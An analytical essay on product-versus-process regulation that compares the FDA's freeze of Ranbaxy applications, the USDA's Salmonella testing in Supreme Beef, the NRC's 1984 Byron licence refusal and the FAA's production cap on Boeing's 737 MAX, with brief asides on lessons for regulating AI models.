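On 25 February 2009, the FDA applied the integrity policy to Ranbaxy. It told the company that it had found a pattern of untrue statements in the company's applications and would stop its normal scientific review of any application containing data developed at Paonta Sahib. The freeze therefore covered drugs whose own applications nobody had shown to be false, but it did not cover Ranbaxy applications that contained no data from the site.

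Two of the frozen applications were for generic versions of esomeprazole, a heartburn drug, and valganciclovir, an antiviral. A 2012 court settlement replaced the terms of the 2009 letter and required an audit of each application. The FDA reported in August 2012 that the valganciclovir application did not appear to contain untrue statements or a pattern of irregular data. It reached the same conclusion about the esomeprazole application on 4 November 2014, more than five and a half years after the freeze.

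But on that same day in November, the FDA took back the "tentative approvals" it had given both drugs in 2008. A generic drug gets tentative approval when it meets the FDA's requirements but a patent or another company's exclusive rights still block its sale. In its letter to Ranbaxy, the FDA said it had granted these two by mistake, at a time when the compliance status of at least one factory named in the applications was unacceptable. Under the FDA's policy, the factory's status was enough to rule out approval even though the data had passed.

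The mistake went back to June 2007. The first company to challenge a drug's patents can win 180 days in which no other generic may compete with it, a right that can be worth several hundred million dollars. It generally loses that right if it does not get tentative approval within 30 months of applying. Two days before the deadline for another drug, tamsulosin, Ranbaxy's lawyers threatened to sue. The FDA gave in and granted tentative approval, and over the following year its staff copied wording from earlier emails to justify four more. The court called the agency's failures "stunning" and compared the process to a children's game of telephone.

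Ranbaxy sued to keep the tentative approvals, on which its claim to the 180 days depended. It argued that the law required only a "full description" of the factory for tentative approval, and that compliance mattered later, at final approval. Judge Beryl Howell answered that the FDA would then have to approve a company that described an outhouse equipped with a child's chemistry set. She ruled for the agency in February 2015, holding that it could make tentative approval depend on good manufacturing practice. She also held that the FDA could correct its own error even after six years, largely because Ranbaxy had hidden how bad its plants were. Ranbaxy's owner, Sun Pharmaceuticals, later abandoned an appeal, as FDAnews' *Sun Pharma Drops Appeal Against FDA* reports.

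The ruling supports regulators less than it appears to. Howell found the statute ambiguous on tentative approval and accepted the FDA's reading because it was reasonable, following the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984. The Supreme Court abandoned that deference in *Loper Bright* in 2024, so a court facing a new question of this kind would have to decide for itself which reading was best. The power to refuse final approval because of conditions at a factory is more secure, since Congress wrote it into the statute and Ranbaxy did not dispute it.

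### Salmonella as evidence of a dirty plant

The FDA judged Paonta Sahib mainly by inspecting it. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) instead tried judging a meat plant by testing its product.

The Federal Meat Inspection Act uses nearly the same words as the drug statute's clause on insanitary conditions. Meat is adulterated if a company prepared, packed or held it in insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health". The USDA must then refuse to mark it "inspected and passed", and without that mark nobody can lawfully sell it. In 1996 the department required meat plants to adopt plans for controlling harmful bacteria and began checking the results by testing finished meat for Salmonella. The rule treated failing three series of tests in a row as a failure to maintain sanitary conditions. The USDA would then suspend inspection, and the plant would have to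 stop selling.

The limit for Salmonella in ground beef was 7.5% of samples. Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2001), in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, describes the USDA's tests of meat from Supreme Beef, a Texas company. In the first series, 47% of samples contained Salmonella. In the second, 20.8% did, although the company claimed that its own parallel samples showed only 7.5%. Five weeks into the third series, the USDA warned the company that it would fail again. Supreme Beef sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave. It won in the trial court and, in December 2001, in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, but by then it was in liquidation.

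The 47% result did not necessarily mean that the plant was dirty, because Supreme Beef ground beef trimmings that it bought from other companies. It argued that the bacteria had arrived with the meat, and the USDA did not dispute this. The USDA replied that a plant buying riskier meat needs stronger controls, which is sensible hygiene. But the court held that the word "rendered" in the statute meant that something in the plant had to make the meat harmful, so the USDA could not use this clause to regulate the condition of meat before it entered the plant.

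The USDA tested only the meat leaving the plant. Suppose one grinder buys trimmings of which 40% carry Salmonella and lowers the rate to 20%, while another buys trimmings at 2% and lets the rate rise to 7%. The first fails and the second passes, even though the second is spreading contamination. To tell them apart, the USDA would also have had to test the meat on arrival, which its rule did not require.

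The USDA's argument had a second gap. Ordinary cooking kills Salmonella, so the law at the time did not treat raw beef as adulterated just because it contained the bacterium. The USDA therefore offered Salmonella as a proxy for whether a plant had proper controls against dangerous bacteria in general. But it claimed only that the same precautions should work against both Salmonella and the bacteria that do make meat unlawful, not that meat with more Salmonella was more likely to contain those bacteria. The court also suspected that the USDA's real aim was to reduce Salmonella itself, which it had no power to do directly.

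The court left open the possibility that tests of finished meat could serve as evidence of conditions in a plant, writing that Supreme Beef "oversimplifies" in arguing that they never could. It distinguished a 1977 case in which another appeals court had upheld an FDA rule requiring companies to heat smoked fish so that botulism bacteria already in the fish could not produce their toxin. That rule governed what companies did inside their plants, while the Salmonella limit in effect governed what grinders bought. Drug law now leaves less room for this dispute because, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the current statute, good manufacturing practice includes managing the risks of raw materials.

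An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer that adapts another company's model. If the finished model often gives dangerous answers, the developer may have weakened its safeguards, or the model may have arrived with weak ones. A regulator that needs to prove a deficient process would have to test the model before and after the developer's work, or examine the work itself. If the law lets it block a model for being dangerous, however, it can rely on the finished model's answers, wherever the fault arose. The USDA could not rely on Salmonella results in this way, because Salmonella was not a lawful ground for refusing the meat and its presence did not prove insanitary conditions at the plant, which were.

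The USDA kept testing after it lost in court, but it now used a bad result as a reason to investigate the plant. *Ruling Won't Halt USDA Tests* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reported that two failed sets of tests would trigger an immediate investigation. The trade magazine Food Engineering describes this as an in-depth review of the plant's safety systems, which would also identify what the company had to correct. The agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman, maintained that the USDA could still close a plant that broke the law, though it would need to find the violation in the plant.

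### Blocked drugs and shortages

Process rules will sometimes block drugs that would have harmed nobody. Nobody can say whether the two Ranbaxy applications were examples. The audits found nothing false in their data, but accurate data about a drug don't show that a badly run plant will make it properly. This uncertainty also weakens any defence of the rule, because the FDA rarely learns whether refusing a drug over its factory prevented any harm.

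The harm done by refusing approval depends largely on who else can supply the drug. On the day the FDA rescinded Ranbaxy's tentative approval for valganciclovir, it gave final approval to competing versions from Dr. Reddy's and Endo. Enforcing the factory rule helped bring generic versions to market in that case, because Ranbaxy's claim to 180 days of exclusivity had been delaying their approval.

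Ranbaxy was the only supplier of oral capsules of ganciclovir, which treats a viral infection that can blind people with weak immune systems. Banning all imports from Paonta Sahib would have cut off the supply. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes that the FDA exempted the drug from its 2008 ban because it considered it important to keep enough available. The agency warned Ranbaxy that it would need a new arrangement, probably with an outside party supervising production and verifying each batch before release.

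This is a good reply to the claim that process rules must cause shortages. A regulator can treat the violation as enough to block a product and still make an exception where blocking it would do more harm than allowing it. But one exemption doesn't show how reliably the FDA does this. Exemptions also work best for drugs that patients already take. When the FDA withholds approval of a new drug, as it did with Camurus's injection, no existing supply runs out, so the harm from the delay is easier to overlook.

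The exemption for ganciclovir is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's reasoning. If tests can't establish the quality of a batch, verifying each batch from a bad factory can't fully substitute for making the drug in a good factory. The agency accepted a greater risk of defective capsules because the drug would otherwise have been unavailable in that form. A company that is the only source of an important drug can expect the same treatment, so it has less reason to fix its factory than a company with competitors does.

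## Nuclear power: the licence refused to the Byron plant in 1984

In January 1984 a federal licensing board refused Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois utility, an operating licence for its Byron nuclear plant because its contractors could not show that their inspectors were qualified. Edison rechecked some 160,000 items of the contractors' work, and the board authorised the licence in October. A drug company can't remedy a bad factory in a similar way, because testing the tablets doesn't make the batch lawful.

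### Two licences and a finding of safety

At that time, a US utility needed a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and later an operating licence to run it. Federal rules also required a quality assurance programme, the system of inspections, records and audits a builder uses to check safety-related work. The rule still exists, and its 2026 text, in CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50*, requires an applicant for a construction permit to describe the programme it will apply to design, fabrication, construction and testing. A utility could let its contractors run their own programmes, as Edison did at Byron, but it remained responsible for them.

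Local groups could contest an application before a licensing board of three administrative judges. The NRC's technical staff took part in the hearing as a separate party, and the losing side could go to an appeal board. To get its licence, the utility had to give reasonable assurance that the plant would not endanger the public.

In 1983, in a case about the Callaway plant in Missouri (ALAB-740), an appeal board explained how poor quality assurance affects that finding. Isolated construction errors do not bar a licence once the utility has corrected them, because some errors are inevitable in building a reactor. But a breakdown in quality assurance can bar a licence if it is large enough to raise legitimate doubt about the plant's overall integrity.

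Under this test, a process failure counts as evidence about the product. The NRC can't examine every weld in a reactor, so it relies on the contractors' inspectors to have caught the bad ones. If those inspectors may have been incompetent, their clean reports are much weaker evidence that the welds are sound. In its last decision on Byron, the appeal board wrote that any doubt about the inspectors' qualifications means "equal doubt" about whether they found all the significant defects. Fitzgerald (1985) sent that decision to the NRC's commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*.

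"Equal" is too strong if it means that the plant's safety is as doubtful as its inspectors' competence. The danger also depends on how well the builders worked, because an incompetent inspector will miss few defects if the welding is good.

### The refusal in January

An NRC team inspected Byron in early 1982, when much of the plant was complete. It found no serious construction defects, but it criticised how the contractors assessed new inspectors, what qualifications they required and how they documented certification.

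The licensing board did not notice this item during its first hearings on quality assurance, in March and April 1983, according to its own account in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984). It noticed only when the local groups asked it to reopen the record. Evidence from August 1983 showed that about half the inspectors at Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, needed more on-the-job training, and that about half needed retesting.

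On 13 January 1984 the board refused the licence. Edison had won on seven of the eight disputed issues and lost on quality assurance. The board was worried mainly about Hatfield and less about Hunter Corporation, which installed the piping. It had not found widespread defects in the plant, but it was "not confident that such problems would have been discovered". It found that Edison had failed to show that the inspectors were competent, but did not find that they were incompetent.

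Edison was already rechecking a sample of the inspectors' work, but the NRC staff could not yet tell the board that this would settle the matter. They asked the board to leave the final judgement to them. The board held that it could not lawfully do so, because the local groups were entitled to contest the evidence at a hearing. It did leave the staff to oversee some other contractors, such as the one for heating and ventilation, whose work Edison was rechecking in full.

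In May an appeal board neither affirmed nor reversed the refusal (ALAB-770). It agreed that the evidence did not support a licence, but held that the licensing board should have waited for the results of the rechecking, which Edison published in February. It ordered a new hearing on whether the rechecking showed that the inspectors were competent and whether Edison had dealt properly with the defects it had found.

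### Checking the inspectors' work again

The programme covered inspections from 1976 to September 1982, after which the contractors certified inspectors under better rules. For each main contractor, Edison listed the inspectors by date of certification and selected every fifth name. The NRC's resident inspector at Byron, William Forney, added the first name on each list and a few people whose files looked weak. The sample included 26% to 27% of the inspectors at each of Hatfield, Hunter and Pittsburgh Testing Laboratory, an independent testing contractor.

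Properly certified inspectors then repeated each sampled inspector's first 90 days of work, as far as they could. Edison and the NRC staff chose this period because the effects of poor training should be clearest at the start. An inspector passed if the second inspector agreed with at least 95% of his decisions on "objective" matters, such as dimensions and materials, and at least 90% of his decisions on welds, which inspectors judge by eye. If he failed, Edison rechecked another 90 days of his work. If he failed again, Edison rechecked all his remaining work of that type and added more inspectors to the sample.

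All the sampled inspectors from the three companies passed on objective matters. On welds, one inspector from Hatfield, one from Hunter and three from Pittsburgh Testing fell below 90%. Four of these five had done no further work that Edison could check, so the programme called their qualifications "indeterminate". That label was generous, because they had failed the only check available. The programme kept their results in the data and picked substitutes, who all passed. The fifth inspector failed again, so Edison rechecked the rest of his work and tested four more Pittsburgh Testing inspectors, who passed.

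The local groups pointed out that 16% of the sampled inspectors across all eight contractors in the programme had missed one of the two thresholds. The board declined to rely on this figure because five of the contractors were outside the scope of the hearing and no one had examined their results there.

The table gives the results for Hatfield's and Hunter's work, with rates calculated from the counts in the board's detailed findings.

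| Work rechecked | Items | Discrepancies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield, objective matters | 63,085 | 2,153 | 3.4% |
| Hatfield, welds | 27,538 | 1,986 | 7.2% |
| Hunter, objective matters | 71,510 | 689 | 1.0% |
| Hunter, welds | 3,725 | 109 | 2.9% |

(The board's overview gives a lower total for Hatfield, 3,661 discrepancies. It seems to count engineering evaluations, some of which covered several discrepancies at once, and to leave out concrete anchors that Pittsburgh Testing had inspected.)

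A discrepancy was a disagreement between two inspectors, and many were harmless. For example, the design allowed a conduit hanger to sit up to 6 inches from its marked position, but the recheck allowed only 3, so a hanger 4 inches off counted as a discrepancy even though it met the design. Sargent & Lundy, which had designed the plant, assessed the discrepancies and concluded that none had "design significance", meaning that none left any part of the plant weaker than the design required.

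The firm analysed 356 of Hatfield's discrepant welds, most of them chosen because they carried heavy loads. In 165 of them, the defect had reduced the weld's strength by between 10% and 100%, and three welds had cracks. The engineers ignored the defective part of each weld, calculated whether the rest of the joint would still hold, and found that it would in every case.

The board at first doubted that so many discrepancies could all be insignificant. It later accepted that the plant's generous safety margins mostly explained why they were. Engineers design a group of joints for the one under the most stress, so the others are stronger than they need to be. Bolts come in fixed sizes, and builders often fit one larger than the design calls for. A structure built to code might carry twice its design load without failing.

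The local groups disputed one case, in which the original inspector had missed a wiring error that would have stopped a damper from closing automatically in certain accidents. Edison replied that operators could have closed the damper by hand, and that workers had already found and repaired the fault during later testing. The board accepted that the error was not significant, but the case suggests that the plant was safe partly because other checks could catch what its inspectors missed.

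### From the sample to the whole plant

The board had two reasons for its conclusion about the plant. First, the sampled inspectors had proved competent, and the others had been selected and trained in the same way, so the board presumed that the inspectors as a group had not overlooked dangerous defects. Second, the recheck had covered a large and varied part of Hatfield's and Hunter's work without finding a defect that mattered, so the rest was probably sound too. A Sargent & Lundy engineer quantified this, claiming 95% confidence that, in general, more than 99% of the two contractors' work met the design requirements.

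Eugene Ericksen, a statistician who testified for the local groups, objected that Edison had not drawn a proper random sample. Some inspectors had no chance of selection, including those with fewer than 50 repeatable inspections. He also argued that 1,000 welds checked by one person provide less information than 1,000 checked by many people, because one person tends to repeat the same mistakes.

The board replied that no inspector's work contained a design-significant defect, so the inspectors did not differ on that measure. This doesn't fully answer the objection. If one inspector in the workforce was incompetent, a random sample of 27% of the inspectors would miss him 73% of the time, and the results could then look as clean as they did. The sample was good evidence about the contractors' general standard of training, but much weaker evidence that no individual inspector was bad.

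Forney tried to reduce this risk by adding the most questionable inspectors to the sample. But in the only figures available, for Hunter's welds, the inspectors he added had a discrepancy rate of 1.5% (9 of 594), against 3.3% (103 of 3,134) for the rest. Ericksen took this as a sign that adding them might have made the results look better. The board answered that this argument could undermine his own side's case, because if the inspectors with the weakest files did no worse than the others, the files may never have been a good reason to doubt anyone's work.

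The board rightly made no finding on this, since the figures came from a few people at one contractor. But they were the only direct evidence in the case on whether the process deficiency predicted bad work, and they suggested that it did not.

Another witness for the groups, the human-factors researcher Dev Kochhar, argued that inspectors do their best work when they are new and then get bored, so their first 90 days would make their work look better than it was overall. None of his own experiments had lasted more than about three hours, and the board thought it too speculative to extrapolate their results to months of work.

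The question of independence was harder to dismiss, because Hatfield's and Hunter's own staff had rechecked their companies' work. The NRC's own weld inspectors examined about 500 of the rechecked welds and found no defects that the rechecks had missed. In many cases the rechecks had been stricter than the welding code. NRC staff also reviewed Sargent & Lundy's assessments. One of them said they had done so "with a more critical eye than usual" and called the firm's programme more than adequate. The groups' engineering witness still wanted an independent review, but he could not identify a biased calculation, and the groups eventually agreed that the evidence did not support his demand.

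Nobody could repeat about 20% of Hatfield's inspections, 30% of Hunter's, or well over half of Pittsburgh Testing's, which mainly concerned soil and concrete. For these, the board relied on similarities in the inspectors' training and in much of the work. For Pittsburgh Testing, it also relied on earlier audits by Edison and inspections by the NRC staff.

The plant's safety margins were reassuring, but they also made it a poor test of its inspectors. If almost no plausible mistake can weaken a structure below its design strength, even a bad inspector will miss nothing important. The board admitted that the absence of significant defects had "limited value" as proof of the inspectors' competence, and relied instead on how often the two sets of inspectors agreed.

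### What the utility had to prove

Edison had the burden of proof from the beginning, so the finding about its contractors did not legally shift that burden, but in practice it gave Edison much more to prove. In December 1984 the appeal board, whose decision Fitzgerald attached to his memo, thought it "highly improbable" that anyone would have raised the question of missed defects if the inspectors' papers had been in order. Because the papers were not in order, Edison had to answer that question, and it was not enough to point out that nobody had found a serious defect.

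According to one filing in the case, now in the NRC's files, the board had to find that Edison had effectively implemented a quality assurance programme during construction, one that gave reasonable assurance of safety. Read strictly, this is close to a one-step test, because good welds cannot change the fact that a programme failed during construction. The appeal board instead asked whether there was reasonable assurance of proper construction "notwithstanding quality assurance issues", as quoted in a later ruling in the NRC's files.

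The result lies between a one-step and a two-step test. Serious doubt about the process was enough to refuse the licence, and the NRC did not have to connect the poor certification to any particular defect. The FDA, by contrast, must connect a factory's failings to a serious risk before it withholds clearance of a 510(k) device. But the Byron applicant could remove the NRC's doubt with evidence about the product.

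The appeal also addressed how much evidence was needed to remove the doubt. The local groups argued that Edison had to show directly that the inspectors had overlooked nothing important, by rechecking enough of the work most critical to safety. The appeal board held that proof of the inspectors' competence was enough, because the original doubt concerned their competence. The findings about the quality of the work were additional evidence that the board did not require. It upheld the October decision, which allowed Edison only to load fuel and run tests at up to 5% of full power until the commissioners had reviewed the case.

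Judged by the results of the recheck, the refusal delayed a sound plant. That counts against the refusal, although the appeal board had agreed that the evidence available in January was not enough for a licence. The following months also showed that the licensing board had known less than it thought about another supplier, Systems Control Corporation, which had made control panels, cable trays and other equipment for Byron. The company's quality assurance was fraudulent, with falsified audit reports and inspections that nobody had performed. In January the licensing board had treated the matter as settled, because it understood that Pittsburgh Testing was rechecking all the accessible equipment.

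This was wrong. During the first 11 months of those checks, Pittsburgh Testing had not inspected some shipments before they left the supplier, and had inspected only a sample of others. A letter from Edison to the NRC in January 1981 had described the checks inaccurately. After further reports of bad welds, the NRC staff made Edison show that all the Systems Control equipment at Byron could bear its loads. Edison made many more checks and very few repairs, and by October everyone agreed that all but one type of equipment was safe. The board left the staff to oversee the unfinished checks on that type.

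The NRC accepted hardware from a fraudulent supplier once Edison had shown that it was sound, whereas the FDA ordinarily won't let a company use genuine data to save a fraudulent application. The NRC's more lenient rule is easier to defend in this case because an engineer can measure a weld without trusting the company that made it, and because the supplier, not Edison, committed the fraud. The rule depends on being able to inspect the product again, which is possible for most of a reactor but may not be for an AI model.

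### When the utility itself is the problem

Rechecking welds can't resolve every objection to a licence. In a 1980 decision on the South Texas Project (CLI-80-32), the NRC's commissioners treated a licensee's lack of character or competence as an independent ground for refusal. A utility could lose its licence for giving up responsibility for building its plant, or for losing track of what its builders were doing, even if the concrete was sound.

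This ground makes sense for an operating licence, since the company that built the plant will then run it for decades. Perfect welds are evidence of how welders and inspectors worked in the past, but poor evidence of whether managers will shut down a reactor when a safety system fails, or report a fault that might cost them money. An NRC study found that the root cause of major construction problems was the failure or inability of some utilities' managers to keep adequate control of their projects. It also found that the NRC had not adequately screened applicants for construction permits for that ability.

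The local groups at Byron had challenged Edison's "ability or willingness" to maintain quality assurance. The board rejected that claim even when it refused the licence in January. It found that Edison had failed to supervise its contractors and had started dealing with their problems too late, but that it was catching up and was not "institutionally unable or unwilling" to run a reliable programme. If the board had accepted the groups' claim, Edison could not have won its licence by reinspecting the plant. It would have had to show that its management had changed, which is much harder to measure than the quality of a weld.

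## Aircraft: limits on Boeing's production after January 2024

In January 2024 a panel came off a nearly new Boeing 737 in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded 171 aircraft of the same variant until airlines had inspected them. It also refused to let Boeing build 737s any faster until the company had fixed its quality control. At Byron, doubts about the contractors' inspectors had been enough to delay a reactor. The FAA had stronger evidence against Boeing's factory, since an aircraft had failed, but it let Boeing keep delivering aircraft.

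### Approving the design, the factory and each aircraft

A US aircraft maker needs a type certificate for its design and a production certificate for its factory, and every aircraft it builds needs an airworthiness certificate. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* sets out what the FAA must find before issuing each certificate.

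A type certificate requires the FAA to find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's standards. A production certificate requires it to find that the copies a company makes will conform to the certified design. This finding is a prediction, which the FAA's regulations support by requiring the company to have a quality system with 15 elements, including internal audits and control of manufacturing processes. An airworthiness certificate requires the FAA to find that an individual aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, after inspection, is in condition for safe operation.

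If an aircraft passes that last check, the FAA "shall" issue the certificate. A good aircraft can therefore fly even if it was built in a badly run plant, although it would be illegal to sell a good drug tablet made in such a plant.

The FAA can suspend or revoke any of the three certificates under section 44709 of the same U.S. Code chapter, *Safety Regulation* (2011). For all three, it must decide after an inspection or investigation that safety in air transport and the public interest require the action. The FAA could therefore suspend a type certificate over a design flaw, or a production certificate over a breakdown in the quality system.

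The FAA usually responds to a fault in aircraft already flying by issuing an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to inspect or repair aircraft of a given type. To issue one, the FAA has to find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, but it doesn't have to find the fault in each aircraft first.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 (also called the MAX 9), lost a door plug at about 14,830 feet while climbing after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed the plane safely.

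The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), someone at Renton removed the four bolts that stopped the plug from sliding upward and opened it so that workers could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place, but nobody created the record. Someone closed the plug without the bolts, and no inspector checked it. Over later flights, the plug moved upward by fractions of an inch until it came off.

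The day after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had inspected them. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) estimated that each inspection would take four to eight hours. The agency reviewed the results from 40 aircraft before approving a more thorough procedure on 24 January. Airlines had inspected 167 of the 171 aircraft by the end of the month and two more by mid-February, and all of them had their bolts. The remaining two were the damaged aircraft and an executive jet whose operator was under sanctions.

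The directive grounded about 170 aircraft to look for a fault that none of the others turned out to have. The order was still reasonable, because the FAA did not yet know how many aircraft had the same problem, and a day's inspection is a small burden compared with a crash. The other aircraft also had the same plug, which might have the same fault, so the FAA could easily link them to the accident without proving anything about how Boeing ran its factory.

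The inspections provide some evidence of how often a bad process produces a bad product. The figure of one aircraft in 171 may greatly understate how often Boeing's workers made the error when they opened a door plug at Renton, because they seldom opened one there and most of the 171 aircraft probably never went through that step. The inspections also covered only the plugs and nearby parts, so they provided no evidence about whether other work at the factory had gone unrecorded.

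### Refusing to let production grow

On the day it approved the inspection procedure, the FAA (2024) told Boeing that it would not allow any expansion of 737 MAX production or approve new production lines until it was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality control problems. The refusal capped production at 38 aircraft a month and applied to the whole MAX family, including the widely sold MAX 8, which the grounding had not affected.

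The FAA cited no section of the statute when it capped Boeing's production. Its power to attach "terms required in the interest of safety" to a production certificate looks like the natural basis for a cap, but in its announcement the agency only refused any future request to expand production. Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls the cap unprecedented.

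The FAA imposed the limit before it had finished auditing the factory. In March it announced the results of a six-week audit of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the 737's fuselage. Auditors found multiple instances where the companies allegedly broke quality control requirements. At Boeing, the problems were in the control of manufacturing processes, the handling and storage of parts, and product control. The FAA gave the companies a summary but published no details, because it was still investigating. An outsider can't tell from the announcement alone whether the violations were mostly trivial or mostly dangerous.

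In June 2025 the NTSB gave a much fuller account, blaming the accident on Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the parts removal process. The written instruction for removing parts was so complex that workers couldn't reliably tell when they needed to create a record. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 the instruction was involved in 16 compliance problems, nine that Boeing disclosed and seven that the FAA raised. The FAA accepted Boeing's fix each time, but the problems continued.

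Board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems could have caught errors of this kind even if workers had made the record and put the bolts back. If he is right, correcting one instruction would not have been enough, which supports restricting the whole factory.

The law also provides a fine of up to $1 million for each aircraft that a manufacturer presents for an airworthiness certificate knowing that it does not match the approved design. The Alaska Airlines aircraft did not match its design, but it would be hard to prove that Boeing knew the bolts were missing. There was no record of the door plug's removal, and none of the door team staff on duty when it was opened said they knew who had opened it. The penalty therefore works poorly against a company whose fault is failing to keep records.

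### From 38 aircraft a month to 47

The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for correcting its problems and reviewed the plan in May 2024. The FAA (2024) required it to cover employee safety reporting, simpler work instructions, closer supervision of suppliers, better training and more internal audits. Boeing also had to explain how it would check that the changes were working.

Boeing's leaders chose six indicators of how well the factory was working, and the FAA helped refine them. The indicators include the share of employees who are proficient, the hours spent redoing work on each aircraft, shortages of parts, and "traveled work", meaning jobs left for a later stage of assembly. The FAA's senior staff began meeting with Boeing weekly to review its performance.

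In October 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month, after its inspectors had extensively reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). In May 2026 Boeing passed another "capstone review", for a rate of 47 a month. The company had tested its production system at that rate before the final review, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. When the FAA announced the two increases, it described its reviews in general terms and gave no score that Boeing had to reach on any indicator.

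News reports disagree about whether production was still capped between those two decisions. AviationPros reported that the FAA had lifted the cap in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* said output was still capped at 42 a month in May 2026. Either way, Boeing sought FAA approval before increasing production again.

Over the same period, the FAA was deciding who should issue airworthiness certificates, a job it can delegate to designated Boeing employees. It had stopped them from certifying the 737 MAX in 2019, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the 787 in 2022, because of production faults (FAA, 2025). The FAA issued every 737 MAX certificate itself until 29 September 2025, when it and Boeing began alternating weeks for some aircraft. In July 2026 it handed the job back to Boeing for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft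 (FAA, 2026).

| From | Approved 737 MAX output per month | Who issued 737 MAX airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | 38 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| May 2026 | 47 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| 20 July 2026 | 47 | Boeing, under FAA oversight |

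By the autumn of 2026, Boeing had permission to build more aircraft than it could produce. Its wing shop at Renton was not keeping up, and Boeing delivered only 32 MAX aircraft in October, according to AviationPros' *Boeing's Max Deliveries Fall To Lowest Count in a Year*. Boeing now plans to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027. That depends partly on a fourth production line, in Everett, Washington, which passed an important regulatory step in November. Boeing still has to complete an FAA audit before the line can start deliveries, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

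### Why the FAA could restrict Boeing without closing the factory

The grounding and the cap were based on different evidence and ended in different ways. An airline could return its aircraft to service by showing that the door plugs were sound. To get the cap lifted, Boeing had to show that the factory had changed, because even many sound aircraft would not prove that workers now recorded the parts they removed.

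In the terms used for model B, the cap is close to a one-step test, because the FAA limited production over a process deficiency without connecting it to a danger in any MAX 8. But the sanction was much milder than blocking a product, since Boeing could sell every aircraft that passed inspection as long as it did not build them any faster. Bank regulators have restricted growth for similar reasons.

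This was possible partly because the law treats the factory and the aircraft separately, so the FAA could hold back one approval without withdrawing the other. It also helped that aircraft, unlike copies of an AI model, leave a factory one at a time and can be counted and inspected individually before an airline takes them. Suspending the production certificate would have been far more drastic for airlines and suppliers. A regulator whose only option is to close the factory may well wait for overwhelming evidence before acting.

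Capping production makes little difference to safety if the error rate stays the same. Suppose one aircraft in 1,000 leaves the factory with a dangerous fault. At 38 aircraft a month, Boeing would deliver a faulty one about every 26 months, and at 47 a month about every 21. To make a larger difference, the cap has to reduce the error rate, either because people make fewer errors when they aren't rushing or because a company that wants to grow has a reason to fix its factory.

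Some evidence supports the first idea. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, said in May 2026 that Renton could not reach 57 aircraft a month, as the company had once hoped, "with our current safety and quality processes". The NTSB also criticised Boeing for not assessing the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce, and a factory that grows slowly needs fewer new people at once. But the NTSB could not determine whether workers had been under harmful pressure to hurry, because it had interviewed too few of them and a long stoppage at Boeing prevented a wider survey.

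The milder sanction also relies on the final inspection of each aircraft, which had already failed. Since the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself in 2023, it must have certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft with the four bolts missing. A final inspector can't check everything behind the insulation and cabin panels. The factory's own records are the main protection against faults like this one, and Boeing had failed to keep them.

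This weakens the FAA's reason for giving certification back to Boeing. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency compared eight months of results from its own inspectors and Boeing's and found them similar. But the two groups worked in alternate weeks, so they generally certified different aircraft. The comparison at Byron was a better test because the second inspectors had checked the same welds as the first. The similar results suggest that Boeing's staff were no worse than the FAA's at the final check, but they don't suggest that either group would notice a missing bolt behind a panel.

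### Too weak, or too slow

The cap did not limit Boeing for much of 2024, because output fell well below 38 a month. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) attributed the fall to investigations and a strike that idled factories for almost eight weeks. This makes it hard to tell what the cap achieved. Ortberg said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). This is Boeing's own figure, and the company had also changed its leadership, training and inspections in the meantime.

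The NTSB's main criticism of the FAA concerned the years before the accident. In the 12 months to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations. None mentioned the instruction for removing parts, although inspectors knew it had a troubled history. The FAA typically discarded enforcement records after five years, which made a ten-year pattern difficult to see. It rated Renton as high risk, but its formula would have given any Boeing factory of that size the same rating, however well run. J. Todd Inman, another board member, added that the FAA did not have enough inspectors to cover every shift.

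CBS News reported the FAA's reply that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of Boeing since the accident. The agency had put more inspectors in the factory. But in October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general identified similar faults in the FAA's audits, and the agency's target dates for correcting them ran as late as March 2028. The FAA was still working on these weaknesses when it relaxed the limits on Boeing. By July 2026 it had approved two increases in output and returned certification to the company.

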